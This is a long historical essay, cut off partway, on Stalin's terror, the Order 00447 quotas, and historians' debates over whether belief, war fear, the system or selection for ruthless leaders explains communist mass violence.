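In December 1929 Stalin announced that the party would liquidate the kulaks "as a class". A month later the Politburo decided that the police would send 60,000 heads of household to camps or shoot them, and deport 150,000 families to the far north, Siberia and other remote regions. Other kulaks would have to move to poor land nearby. In all, the measures were to affect 3 to 5 per cent of peasant households.

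The police soon exceeded these numbers. Viktor Zemskov, a Russian historian who published their records, found that they deported 1,803,392 people in 1930 and 1931. By January 1932 only about 1.3 million remained in the settlements. Most of the others had died or escaped.

The doctrine helps explain why the police deported whole families. If Stalin had only wanted grain, he could have taken it and kept the farmers, who were often the most productive in the village. Instead he barred kulaks from the collective farms because he thought they would wreck the farms from within. Excluding them made the farms less productive, which is some evidence that he believed what he said about class enemies.

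Stalin also had a practical motive. In Meduza's *'Bolshevik politics was warfare'* (2023), the historian Ronald Suny explains that by 1928 the factories had too little to offer peasants in exchange for grain, so the peasants held it back or sold it to private traders. He describes collectivisation as a war to break their resistance. Deporting the kulaks, the most independent families, frightened the rest into joining the collective farms, and the farms also got the kulaks' animals and tools.

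Stalin's speech of December 1929 suggests that the timing of the attack on the kulaks depended on grain supplies. He said that in 1927 the kulaks had sold about 2.1 million tonnes of grain outside the villages, while collective and state farms had sold only 0.6 million. By 1929, he said, these farms could supply more than the kulaks had. He had considered the kulaks enemies in 1927 too, but he waited until he thought he could replace their harvest.

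### Order 00447

Many of the deported peasants ran away from the settlements or returned home after serving sentences, and by 1937 officials were complaining about them. According to *The Great Terror* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002), the Politburo told regional leaders on 2 July to register all kulaks and criminals who had come back. The leaders had five days to report how many they wanted to shoot and how many to imprison. The police chief of Western Siberia listed 10,924 people for execution, and Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, listed 8,500.

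Yezhov, the head of the secret police, adjusted the figures and signed Order 00447 on 30 July. The order also covered priests, former members of other parties, people who had fought for the Whites, and thieves. Panels of three officials, usually the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, were to decide the cases after a "swift and simplified" investigation.

These are some of the original quotas, from the text of the order in Ezhov's *Mass Repressions* (1937), from Jansen and Petrov, and from The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*:

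| Place | Executions | Camp or prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow region | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Leningrad region | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Western Siberia | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Belorussia | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 20,800 |
| Prisoners already in camps | 10,000 | none |
| **Whole country, July 1937** | **75,950** | **193,000** |
| **Actual total by November 1938** | **387,000** | **380,000** |

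The order's rules made it easy to kill fewer people. Regional chiefs could go below their quotas on their own authority but had to ask Yezhov before exceeding them (Orton, 2023, *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*). Moscow repeatedly approved their requests to exceed them. By early October, the panel in Western Siberia had sentenced almost 14,000 people to death, nearly three times its quota.

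Order 00447 accounts for about half of the executions in the Great Terror. Most of the rest came from "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities. Khlevniuk's *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) gives totals of 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences from October 1936 to November 1938. Orton's introduction gives a figure of seven million people sent to the camps in 1937 and 1938, far more than the archives support.

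The choice of victims is a good test of whether doctrine drove the killing. *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs* (Graziosi, 2008) reviews a study of the Terror by the French historian Nicolas Werth. The police wiped out about 90 per cent of the clergy, as militant atheists might have wished. But former Mensheviks, who were Marxists and also wanted a classless society, were in much more danger than the deported kulaks, the class enemies named in the title of the police order. The police arrested about 90 per cent of the former Mensheviks and only about 10 per cent of the men among the deported kulaks.

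Marxism also gave no reason to single out Poles. The police arrested about 120,000 of the 636,000 Poles in the Soviet Union and shot four fifths of those arrested. A Pole was twenty times as likely as a Russian to be a victim. When Yezhov reported on these arrests, Stalin congratulated him and told him to go on clearing out the "Polish filth" in the interests of the USSR, without mentioning communism.

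### Fear of war

Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin's fear of war explains much of the terror of 1937–38. Stalin expected an invasion and thought hidden enemies would help the invaders, as a "fifth column" was said to be doing in the Spanish Civil War. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936 and signed a pact with Japan that November. On 2 June 1937 Stalin told his military council that the army officers he had just arrested had wanted to turn the Soviet Union into "a second Spain".

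The American historian J. Arch Getty objects that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign threat. Khlevniuk replies that Getty ignores the national operations, which were meant to destroy supposed foreign agents. The order also lists "fascist" and spy groups among its targets.

Fear of war explains the attack on Poles and Germans better than Marxism does. It also fits the regional arrest rates, which were highest in Karelia, on the Finnish border, at 3 per cent of the population. But it doesn't explain why the order set aside 10,000 executions for people who were already imprisoned, or why the police were to shoot horse thieves. Khlevniuk himself thinks historians should combine several explanations.

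A ruler who feared invasion could also believe in communism. If he thought capitalist states were bound to attack the first socialist country, he had learned that partly from Marxism.

### Habits from the world war

Peter Holquist, in *Making War, Forging Revolution* (2002), traces Soviet violence to methods that governments on all sides used in the First World War. These governments registered and watched their populations, and moved people they distrusted. The tsar's army, for example, deported Jews and Germans from the areas near the front. Holquist thinks the Bolsheviks differed mainly in that they kept using these methods in peacetime, to remake society.

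Graziosi's review gives evidence of such habits. The police began keeping files on suspect groups soon after the revolution, and the fifteen or so categories they were watching in 1937 were much the same as in 1922. Most senior policemen had joined during the civil war, when the secret police in the Siberian province of Altai executed 10,000 people in one year.

Wartime habit explains how the state could kill so many people so quickly, but not why it decided to. France and Britain also fought in the world war but did not go on to shoot hundreds of thousands of their own citizens. To explain the decision, Holquist relies on the Bolsheviks' wish to remake society, so his account depends on their beliefs as well as on habit.

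### Baberowski's change of mind

The German historian Jörg Baberowski used to attribute Stalin's violence to ideas. In *Der Rote Terror* (2003), he followed the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who compared modern states to gardeners because they plan an orderly society and treat the people who don't fit it as weeds to be pulled up.

Some years later Baberowski agreed to revise the book for an English translation, but he recalls in *Scorched Earth* (2012) that much of it now "read like nonsense" to him, so he wrote a new book instead. The documents he had read in the meantime convinced him that Stalin had personally started and directed the killing. He also noticed that when Stalin and his associates discussed their supposed enemies, they talked about how to arrest, torture and kill people, not about the bright new world.

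Baberowski concluded that "ideas do not kill". He now thinks communism gave Stalin a justification for murder but did not require him to murder. In his view, Stalin killed to keep power and because he enjoyed it, and each round of killing made him fear revenge and kill again. As evidence of Stalin's cruelty, Baberowski cites the words "beat them, beat them", which Stalin wrote on reports about prisoners. He also describes a bodyguard imitating Zinoviev pleading for his life while Stalin laughed so hard that he had to beg for a pause, though that story comes from a defector's memoir.

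The silence about the bright new world is weaker evidence than Baberowski suggests, because people who already agree on a purpose rarely discuss it while planning the work. Stalin did use Marxist theory in a private letter in 1932 to argue for shooting people who stole from collective farms. Baberowski also points out that Stalin kept the orders he had signed in his own archive and would probably not have understood why anyone called him a murderer, which suggests that he thought he was in the right.

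Stalin's cruelty explains the timing no better than the doctrine does, because he was presumably just as cruel in 1926. By 1937, though, the rest of the leadership could no longer stop him. His character and power together explain the scale of the killing better than his Marxism does. The doctrine contributed the idea that whole categories of people were enemies, and it gave officials a reason to obey that they could respect.

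### Whether the organisers believed their victims guilty

Officials set the quotas for Order 00447 before they had investigated anyone, which suggests that guilt did not matter to them. They could have taken the numbers from files on people they already considered dangerous, but the number of dangerous people in Western Siberia cannot have changed as much as the region's quota did. Within a few months, Moscow cut the region's request for executions by more than half and then let it shoot more people than it had first asked for.

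Yezhov seems to have known that he was killing innocent people. According to Uspensky, a regional police chief, Yezhov told a meeting in July 1937 that inevitably "a certain number of innocent people will be annihilated too". Uspensky said this under arrest in 1939, when his interrogators wanted evidence against Yezhov, but Jansen and Petrov found similar wording in two other sources.

Policemen lower down had even less reason to believe in the conspiracies, because they were inventing them. In Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, the police chief's "intellectuals" wrote the confessions from two standard models, one for ringleaders and one for their agents, and men known as "breakers" forced the prisoners to sign. Graziosi reports that some policemen may have started the operation with enthusiasm, but many began drinking heavily as they realised how many of their victims were innocent.

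It is harder to tell what Stalin believed. In July 1937 the party leader of Tajikistan reported in a letter that he had expelled an official named Shotemur for "counter-revolutionary activities". Stalin wrote on the letter that Shotemur should be expelled as an English spy, as if he could choose the crime himself. But in October he sent Yezhov a private note about Yakov Yakovlev, who had been in charge of farming during collectivisation. Stalin asked why Yakovlev and his wife had gone abroad every year, and told Yezhov to make them reveal what they were hiding. He would not have needed to ask if he had thought the spying was entirely invented.

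Stalin and Yezhov could have believed in the danger without believing that each victim was guilty. Suppose they thought one in twenty of the people on their lists would help an invader, but could not tell which. Shooting the first 75,950 would then have killed about 3,800 future traitors and 72,000 harmless people. They would have accepted that result if they feared one surviving traitor more than they minded nineteen innocent deaths, and Yezhov's remark suggests that they did.

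## Whether leaders' intentions or the system explain what happened

Since the 1950s historians have argued about how much of Soviet history to attribute to the leader, to the party and police, and to the rest of society. Yezhov's police could not have shot hundreds of thousands of people without Stalin's approval, but Stalin also needed police who would fill their quotas and ask for larger ones. If almost any ruler of a one-party state would have acted as he did, Stalin's beliefs mattered little, however sincere.

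### The totalitarian school

Historians of the totalitarian school explained Soviet history mainly by a ruling party with total aims and total control. The political scientist Carl Friedrich gave them a definition. In 1953 he listed five features of a totalitarian dictatorship, and three years later he and Zbigniew Brzezinski added the last of these six:

1. an official ideology
2. a single mass party, usually under one leader
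3. a police force that rules by terror
4. a near-monopoly of the means of mass communication
5. a near-monopoly of weapons
6. central direction of the economy

Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both fitted the list. Nothing on it concerns what the leader believes, since a party can have an official ideology whether or not its leader accepts it.

Many members of this school took little interest in the dictators themselves, although people often assume it blamed everything on their wickedness. Davies and Harris point out that these scholars treated the leader as a function of the system and did hardly any research on Lenin's or Stalin's personality and ideas. The sociologist Alex Inkeles thought scholars should avoid explaining a dictator's actions by caprice or paranoia, and preferred to cite an ideological "mystique" that the whole leadership shared. Tucker (1965), in *The Dictator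 and Totalitarianism*, complained that scholars might understand the dictator's mind little better than Plato did when he sketched the tyrant.

Khlevniuk (2009), in *Stalin as dictator*, says that the totalitarian model assumed the system would collapse without Stalin. Someone who held this view could still ignore Stalin's beliefs, because a system can need a dictator without needing a particular man. But the system survived Stalin's death in 1953, and his successors gave up mass terror while keeping the party, the ideology and the planned economy. This was hard to reconcile with Brzezinski's 1956 argument that terror must increase as a totalitarian regime becomes more stable. In 1953 the political scientist Merle Fainsod had called terror the "linchpin" of totalitarianism, but ten years later he wrote only that every totalitarian regime makes some place for it.

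Tucker concluded that Stalin's mind was one cause of the terror. He named two others, the Bolshevik revolutionary tradition and the heritage of old Russia, in a passage that Hoffmann quotes in an obituary of Tucker.

Scholars of this generation could not use the Soviet archives. For *The Great Terror* (1968), the British historian Robert Conquest combined official Soviet publications with testimony from people who had escaped to the West. According to *Creating the Stalinist other* (Galy 2013), he also learned from the official lies, because they showed what the government wanted to hide. Refugees could describe arrests and camps in detail, but few had seen how the Politburo made its decisions.

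Richard Pipes and Martin Malia, two of the school's best-known historians, explained the system's origins differently. Pipes traced it to Russia's long tradition of autocracy, while Malia traced it to socialism itself. Malia argued that full equality requires abolishing private property, profit and the market. Because these do not disappear on their own, a party has to destroy them by force, and in doing so it takes control of everything people had organised for themselves. In *The Soviet Tragedy*, he added that the noble aim made matters worse because it made the coercion seem legitimate.

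In Malia's account, ideology therefore matters enormously but the leader's private sincerity matters much less, because a party that sets out to abolish the market has to use force whether its leader is a believer or a careerist. The argument does not explain why the amount of force varied so much. The Soviet Union's legal market was no larger in 1970 than in 1937, but the police were no longer shooting a thousand people a day.

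### The revisionist school

From the 1970s, revisionist historians stressed society, institutions and disorder over control from the top. Leopold Haimson anticipated them in 1964 when he argued that Russian workers were already moving towards revolution before the First World War. If he was right, the Bolsheviks had more popular support in 1917 than earlier scholars thought.

Sheila Fitzpatrick studied the many workers whom the party promoted into offices and colleges under Stalin, and who had their own reasons to support him. In *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985), J. Arch Getty used the Smolensk party archive to describe a chaotic party whose local bosses often escaped Moscow's control, and a Stalin who improvised from one crisis to the next. Fainsod had already found disobedience and disorder in the same files in the 1950s, so both schools had evidence that Moscow's control was incomplete.

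Gábor Rittersporn went furthest, arguing that popular anger at corrupt and incompetent officials set off the struggles of 1936 to 1938. If he was right, a leader's intentions explain little of the Great Terror.

Other revisionists gave Stalin a larger role than the totalitarian school did. Moshe Lewin thought the country could have reached socialism more gently if Lenin had lived to continue the New Economic Policy. Malia, in *Judging Nazism and Communism*, called such historians "soft" revisionists because they regarded Stalin as a departure from Lenin's path. Those he called "hard" revisionists thought Stalin's first five-year plan had fulfilled the revolution, with enthusiastic support from below. Lewin's view depends heavily on who was in charge. Malia, a conservative opponent of both groups, thought Lenin's party could not have taken a gentler path for long.

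### Why the quarrel grew bitter

Both sides had political reasons to distrust each other. Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused two founders of Columbia University's Russian Institute of belonging to a communist conspiracy, and revisionists were reminded of this when critics questioned their motives. Many revisionists had also come of age during the Vietnam War, and their critics suspected that anger at the American government had made them too kind to its enemy.

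The quarrel peaked in 1986 and 1987 in the journal *The Russian Review*, after Fitzpatrick called for a social history of Stalinism. Pavlova (2001), who is hostile to the revisionists, describes the exchange in *Contemporary Western Historians on Stalin's Russia in the 1930s*. The historian Peter Kenez complained that Getty gave more space to a 1935 exchange of party cards than to mass murder, and compared this to writing the history of a shoe factory at Auschwitz. Getty replied that no revisionist denied the importance of the state's intervention in society.

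The number of victims made the dispute worse. Getty's 1985 book referred to "thousands" of executions. The police's own records, which historians read a few years later, list 681,692 executions for 1937 and 1938, compared with several million in some older estimates. In a later letter to the journal *Slavic Review*, Kenez wrote that the lower figure did not change his view of the regime, because scholars had known enough in the 1950s to call it monstrous.

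Paul Hollander, who also wrote to *Slavic Review*, objected above all that the revisionists showed no moral indignation and made the Soviet system seem less responsible for the suffering it caused. His worry is understandable, but explaining that suffering need not excuse anyone. If villagers denounced a neighbour out of spite and he was shot to fill a quota Stalin had set, the villagers' guilt does not reduce Stalin's.

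Fitzpatrick (2007) argues in *Revisionism in Soviet History* that Cold War passions hid an ordinary academic dispute between social historians and the political historians who dominated the field. She thinks a new generation of historians changed the field more than new evidence did. That may be true of the 1970s, when there was little new evidence, but it fits the years after 1991 less well.

Historians continued to trade insults after the Soviet Union collapsed. Gomstyn (2004) recounts in *Historians Still Debating What Fueled the Survival of the USSR* that in 2000 Malia accused Getty of presenting denial as social science. Getty answered that Malia was a specialist on the nineteenth century who had never done original research on the Soviet period.

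### What the archives did to each side

Archival documents ruled out the idea that the Great Terror happened without Stalin or against his wishes. Khrushchev had told the party in 1956 that Yezhov sent Stalin 383 lists of people for sentencing, most of them to death. Historians have since studied the lists, most of which bear Stalin's signature, and the Politburo's orders for the mass operations of 1937. Davies and Harris report that even Getty had come to agree with Khlevniuk and others that Stalin dominated policy completely wherever he took an interest.

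The same archives also contain evidence that much went on without Stalin. Getty found that Stalin took no part in 89 per cent of the Politburo's decisions during his long holidays in the mid-1930s. Formal Politburo meetings also became rare, falling from seven or eight a month in 1930 to never more than one a month in 1936, according to Getty's *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2009).

Khlevniuk sees the decline in meetings as a sign of personal dictatorship. Getty compares it to how a prime minister runs a cabinet. A planned economy produced far more decisions than a committee could discuss, so members settled most of them by a quick vote, and each man kept real influence over his own field.

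The 89 per cent figure is easy to misread because it counts every decision equally. Stalin could have taken part in only 110 of 1,000 Politburo decisions in a summer and still decided who lived and who died, if his 110 included the grain quotas and the arrests and the other 890 were about factory managers and railway wagons. The economic historian R. W. Davies found a similar pattern in farming, where Stalin managed the grain collections in detail but took much less interest in livestock.

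Stalin could also influence a decision without taking part in it, because his colleagues tried to guess what he wanted, especially later in the 1930s. Davies notes that disagreements almost never appear in the Politburo's records, so historians usually cannot tell when its members were guessing.

Still, Getty's count is good evidence that the state could do its routine work without Stalin. After the war he worked less and left most economic decisions to the Council of Ministers. His inner circle learned to make decisions together, and they carried on smoothly when he died.

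Mass repression depended heavily on Stalin. Three weeks after his death, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people, nearly half of the prisoners in the camps and labour colonies, though it excluded most political prisoners. Lavrenty Beria, who proposed it, had run Stalin's secret police and is rarely described as an idealist. Repression could therefore ease without a more sincere leader.

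### Where historians stand now

Most younger historians use work from both the totalitarian and revisionist schools. Edele (2020), in *Debates on Stalinism*, rejects as a myth the usual story that revisionists replaced the totalitarian school and "post-revisionists" then replaced the revisionists. He argues that the later groups never fully escaped the totalitarian framework, which captured something essential about Stalinism when historians applied it to evidence. *Really-Existing Revisionism*, a 2001 editorial in the journal *Kritika*, gives one reason for this. Revisionists defined themselves against the totalitarian school, so they often kept its questions and reversed its answers, for example by replacing history "from above" with history "from below".

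Kirmse, in *Revision without 'Revisionism'* (2025), gives the revisionists more credit. He thinks most work of the past thirty years at least partly reflects their questions and methods, although some scholars are lobbying to bring back the concept of "totalitarianism". Siegelbaum, in *A Response to Revision without 'Revisionism'*, agrees with him that historians should discard both labels. Vassilenko, in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), writes that the totalitarian picture has returned to favour outside universities since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

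The argument about leaders and systems continues without the labels. In *Reflections on Stalinism*, their 2024 collection of essays by twelve senior scholars, Getty and Siegelbaum return to the question of whether powerful people make history or are its product.

### Whether collectivisation needed Stalin

Forced collectivisation is the most useful case for testing whether leaders' intentions or the system explain what happened, because the party had a choice. When the state ran short of grain in 1928, party leaders argued about what to do.

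In the first volume of his biography of Stalin (2014), Stephen Kotkin argues that forced collectivisation of the whole country would almost certainly not have happened if Stalin had died in the 1920s. Other leaders also thought socialism required large collective farms, but Kotkin doubts that any of them would have forced more than a hundred million peasants into them, or continued when this led to revolt and famine. He thinks Stalin did so partly because he was a convinced Marxist. On this account, Stalin's sincerity contributed to millions of deaths, since a cynic might have given up a policy that endangered his own rule. But the claim depends on a judgement about Stalin's mind, which Fitzpatrick thinks historians often cannot know.

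Stephen Cohen, in *Bukharin and the Bolshevik Revolution* (1973), argued that Bukharin offered a realistic alternative to forced collectivisation. Bukharin wanted to pay peasants more for grain, make more goods for them to buy, and draw them into cooperatives over many years. Industry would have grown more slowly. His allies included Alexei Rykov, who headed the government, and Mikhail Tomsky, who led the trade unions. Cohen and Kotkin both think forced collectivisation depended on Stalin, but Kotkin doubts that Bukharin could have led the country in his place.

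Others doubt that the party would have accepted Bukharin's programme. Tucker writes in his biography of Stalin that most members preferred a policy against the kulaks, and that Stalin had put collectivisation on the agenda by 1926. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees with him on both points. Malia calls the Bukharin alternative a fantasy, because the party elite would never have accepted a permanent mixed economy. Bukharin had also defended one-party rule, so even if he had won in 1928, a later leader could have reversed his policy and no voter or court could have prevented it.

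In his 1962 essay "Was Stalin Really Necessary?", the economist Alec Nove argued that the system pushed its leaders towards force. The Bolsheviks would not share power, and they governed a country of small farmers who they expected would become capitalists. They also wanted heavy industry quickly, partly for defence. To feed the new industrial towns, they had to coerce the peasants into giving up grain for little in return, and coercion on that scale favoured a harsh leader. Nove did not think this made all of Stalin's cruelty necessary.

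Nearly all the governments of Eastern Europe began to collectivise farming after the Second World War, which supports Nove's view, although they were copying the Soviet Union and often under its pressure. Yugoslavia abandoned this policy in 1953 and Poland in 1956. Both then kept one-party rule for more than thirty years with most of their farmland in private hands, so one-party rule did not make collective farms unavoidable. Their leaders knew what had happened in the Soviet Union, but Mao knew it too and took collectivisation further than Stalin had.

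A Politburo without Stalin would probably have seized grain in bad years and treated the kulaks harshly. Bukharin himself supported the emergency seizures of early 1928. Such a Politburo is much less likely to have forced most peasants into collective farms within a few years and gone on exporting grain during a famine. Stalin seems to have been necessary for a disaster on this scale, and one-party rule explains why nobody could stop him.

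### Five leaders compared

If sincerity had a large and simple effect, comparing leaders might reveal it. The table summarises how strongly five leaders seem to have believed in the communist goal and what happened while they ruled. The evidence is much thinner for Mao and Brezhnev than for Stalin.

| Leader | Belief in the goal | Country and limits on his power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
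| Lenin | Probably strong | Peasant country in civil war; colleagues argued with him | Terror, and a famine that killed about five million |
| Stalin | Firm Marxist; less clear about equality | Peasant country at first; nobody could stop him by 1937 | Six to eight million deaths from collectivisation; about 700,000 people shot in 1937 and 1938 |
| Mao | Probably strong | Peasant country; colleagues rarely dared to oppose him | Most estimates of famine deaths run from 16 to 45 million |
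| Brezhnev | Unclear, perhaps weak | Mostly urban country; colleagues could remove him | No mass killing at home; prison for dissidents; invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan |
| Gorbachev | Strong at first, gone by the end | Mostly urban country; colleagues could remove him | More than a hundred deaths in Baku and smaller numbers elsewhere; contested elections; the end of the Soviet Union |

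Even five cases can disprove a universal rule. Lenin and Mao believed in a classless society and still did great harm, so a ruler's belief in one clearly does not protect his people. Brezhnev was more restrained, and if his belief was as weak as it seems, restraint does not require strong belief either.

Five cases cannot show whether belief makes mass death more likely, because one doubtful judgement about a single leader can create an apparently striking pattern. Suppose a historian counts everyone except Brezhnev as a believer. Three of the four believers presided over millions of deaths, and the only unbeliever did not. But a name drawn at random would be one of the two less deadly leaders 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose the historian also counts Gorbachev as an unbeliever, because Gorbachev had given up on communism by 1991. Then all three believers presided over millions of deaths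 and neither unbeliever did, a result that drawing two names at random would produce only one time in ten.

Even if the leaders' beliefs divided them perfectly, the division would have other explanations. Lenin, Stalin and Mao governed peasant countries in the first decades after a revolution, while Brezhnev and Gorbachev governed an industrial country whose officials remembered the Great Terror and did not want another. The age of the regime therefore separates the five men as well as their beliefs do. They were also not independent cases, since Stalin inherited Lenin's party and Mao's planners copied Stalin's.

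Historians learn more from a change of leader that leaves the system in place, as when Stalin died in March 1953. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 such changes in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They included only rulers who died in office from illness or accident, so that a failing economy would not have caused the change. Economic growth shifted noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. This suggests that individual rulers matter most where nobody can restrain them, but Jones and Olken did not measure the rulers' beliefs.

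## Whether the struggle for power selected ruthless leaders

If a country's economy changes course when an autocrat dies, as Jones and Olken found, it matters who becomes the autocrat. A communist leader usually reached the top by beating colleagues who wanted the same post. A minister who loses an election in a democracy can try again in a few years, so he can accept defeat rather than do something he thinks is wrong. In a one-party state, the winner could take away the loser's career, freedom or life. People who were willing to betray allies or call in the police might therefore have won more often than people who weren't, whatever the party's founders had intended.

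### Hayek's three reasons

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this argument in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He was answering people who thought totalitarian governments were brutal only because thugs happened to found them, and that decent people could run the same system well.

Hayek wrote that a leader needs a large, disciplined group of followers who think alike, and he gave three reasons why such a group would attract the worst people. First, educated people disagree about more things, so the largest group with similar views will be one with low moral and intellectual standards. Second, this group is still too small, so the leader adds people Hayek called the "docile and gullible", who have no strong convictions and accept whatever they hear often enough. Third, Hayek wrote that people agree more easily on hating an enemy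 or envying the rich than on any positive task, so the leader unites his followers against somebody.

Later in the chapter Hayek argued that some of the work done by the officials whom the leader promotes is cruel, so people with moral objections will avoid it. He quoted the economist Frank Knight, who thought a person who disliked power was about as likely to hold it as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

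Hayek's first two reasons fit the Nazis better than the Bolsheviks. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) describes the Bolsheviks of February 1917 as a band of about 20,000 professional revolutionaries, most of them well educated. Hayek also gave no good evidence that people with less schooling have lower morals. His third reason fits the communists well, since they blamed kulaks and "wreckers" for one failure after another.

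Hayek meant the chapter as a warning about economic planning. Critics point out that Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways after 1945 without becoming a dictatorship, and his defenders reply that Britain never tried the complete central planning he had in mind. That is fair, but British voters could also remove their government, and did so in 1951. Ruthless people may benefit more when voters lack that power than they do from planning.

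Hayek's argument allows for the winners to have been sincere believers. He wrote that socialism could be put into practice only by methods that most socialists disapproved of. If so, believers with scruples about those methods drop out, but a believer without such scruples can stay and rise.

### A numerical example

Suppose 10,000 people join a party and one in ten is ruthless. To reach the leadership, they have to survive five stages, such as a purge or a contest for a regional post. Each stage keeps 60 per cent of the ruthless people and 30 per cent of the others.

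| Stage | Ruthless people left | Others left | Ruthless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 600 | 2,700 | 18% |
| 2 | 360 | 810 | 31% |
| 3 | 216 | 243 | 47% |
| 4 | 130 | 73 | 64% |
| 5 | 78 | 22 | 78% |

Each stage doubles the odds that a survivor is ruthless. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five stages, a probability of about 78 per cent. In this example, the proportion of ruthless people rises without anyone planning it or becoming more ruthless.

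Suppose also that 70 per cent of the entrants sincerely believe in the party's goal, and that sincerity has nothing to do with ruthlessness or survival. Then 70 per cent of the survivors are sincere too, but people who are both sincere and ruthless rise from 7 per cent of the party to 55 per cent of its leadership. Knowing that most of these leaders were sincere would therefore not help anyone predict how they would treat their opponents.

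The result depends on the assumed size of the advantage. If each stage kept 40 per cent of the ruthless instead of 60, the ruthless would make up only about 32 per cent of the survivors. The example also assumes that ruthlessness is a fixed trait, that it helps equally at every stage, and that people do not unite against a rival because they fear him.

Ruthlessness and sincerity may also be related. If believers find it easier to be ruthless because they think the cause excuses them, the leaders who survived the struggle for power will be more sincere than the people who joined the party. But they may be less sincere if careerists are better at passing tests of loyalty.

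### How Stalin won

Lenin's criticism of Stalin came close to Hayek's point. In notes dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, after a series of strokes, Lenin warned that Stalin had concentrated "unlimited authority" in his hands and might not use it carefully enough. He then called Stalin "too rude" to be General Secretary and proposed replacing him with someone more tolerant, more loyal and more considerate to his comrades. Lenin didn't accuse Stalin of lacking belief. He had more doubts about the Marxism of Bukharin, whom he called the favourite of the whole party.

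Stephen Kotkin questions whether Lenin dictated these notes, though most historians accept them. Party leaders had them read to delegates at the congress of May 1924. Stalin offered to resign, but his colleagues kept him. Zinoviev and Kamenev supported him because they feared Trotsky more.

The post of General Secretary was only two years old. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had announced Stalin's appointment in April 1922 in a brief notice (translated as *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*) that listed Molotov as another of the three secretaries. Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not then especially prestigious. It kept the party's records and assigned officials to jobs around the country.

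In the usual account, Stalin used the Secretariat to fill the regions with his own men, who then voted for him at party congresses. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Harris found little evidence of it in the archives. Party membership had passed 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and the Secretariat could barely keep up. According to its own files, it was assigning officials "completely blindly".

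Harris thinks that Stalin won because local party secretaries felt he served their interests. In late 1923 Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop appointing local officials. Many secretaries were already struggling with feuds, tiny budgets and untrained staff. They thought elections would make things worse, and they could also have lost their jobs. According to Davies and Harris, the most useful thing the Secretariat produced was information about what these officials wanted. Stalin encouraged their dislike of party democracy and used it to limit the spread of his rivals' ideas. By the time he imposed impossible targets on the same officials under the first five-year plan, they had helped to destroy the means of stopping him.

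Stalin could still have placed a few trusted men in important posts, even if most appointments were blind, such as Kaganovich, who ran one of the Secretariat's main departments from 1922. But if Harris is even mostly right, Stalin beat Trotsky by protecting officials rather than by frightening them. Losing was also fairly safe at the time, and Stalin made it deadly only after he had won. The party expelled Trotsky in 1927 and sent him into exile, but it did not shoot him.

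Ruthlessness also can't have clearly distinguished Stalin from Trotsky. Trotsky had taken officers' families hostage during the civil war and helped crush the Kronstadt sailors. He had also opposed earlier groups that wanted more party democracy, and Harris thinks he took up the demand in 1923 mainly to rally members against the leadership. In the numerical example, most of the people left by the final stage are ruthless, so the winner needs some other advantage. Part of Stalin's advantage was that he understood what provincial officials feared. He was also readier than most to turn on his allies. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then Bukharin against those two, and finally attacked Bukharin.

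### The successions after Stalin and Mao

Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, studied four struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. He describes this kind of politics as a "knife fight with weird rules" and found that the outcome depended on personal prestige, compromising material about rivals, control over which body took the decision, and the attitude of the army and police. This contradicts the expectation of many political scientists that the winners would be those who offered their colleagues better policies and more favours.

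In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, refused to accept the decision and used military aircraft to bring the larger Central Committee to Moscow. At its meeting, he accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. The committee sided with Khrushchev. Soon afterwards, Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov.

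In China, Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, lost power to Deng Xiaoping although the two had few real disagreements over policy. Hua offered to resign in August 1980, but the party kept him on as chairman until the following June for the sake of appearances while his opponents prepared harsher criticism of him. Torigian thinks Hua chose not to fight because he did not want to put the party through another crisis. Torigian also thinks Deng may well have pressed for the invasion of Vietnam in 1979 partly to show that he controlled the army.

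Torigian concludes that the winners were "the ones with the most aggressive political styles", and that men who preferred to share power, such as Hua and the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov, lost. Hua's defeat fits the selection argument closely, since he had a scruple that Deng did not share. Malenkov's fits it less well, because he was willing to share power with his colleagues but had helped to organise purges under Stalin.

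Prestige mattered as well as aggression. Generals admired Deng for the campaigns he had helped lead in the civil war, and Hua had no such record. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, a review of Torigian's book, Shih names prestige and the ability to mobilise the army and police as the two things that decided who won.

The first of the four struggles counts against a simple version of the argument, because it suggests that an ambitious man could lose by seeming too dangerous. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was the most feared of Stalin's heirs. His colleagues joined to arrest him in June 1953 and had him shot that December.

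### Promotion and grain in the Great Leap

Most officials were competing for promotion rather than for the top post. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked whether this competition made the Chinese famine worse. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee ranked below full members. An alternate who ran a province could hope for promotion to full member, which brought much more power and status. A full member had little chance of rising further, because the Politburo was in practice reserved for veterans of the revolution's early campaigns. If ambition drove officials to take too much grain, alternates should have taken more than full members did.

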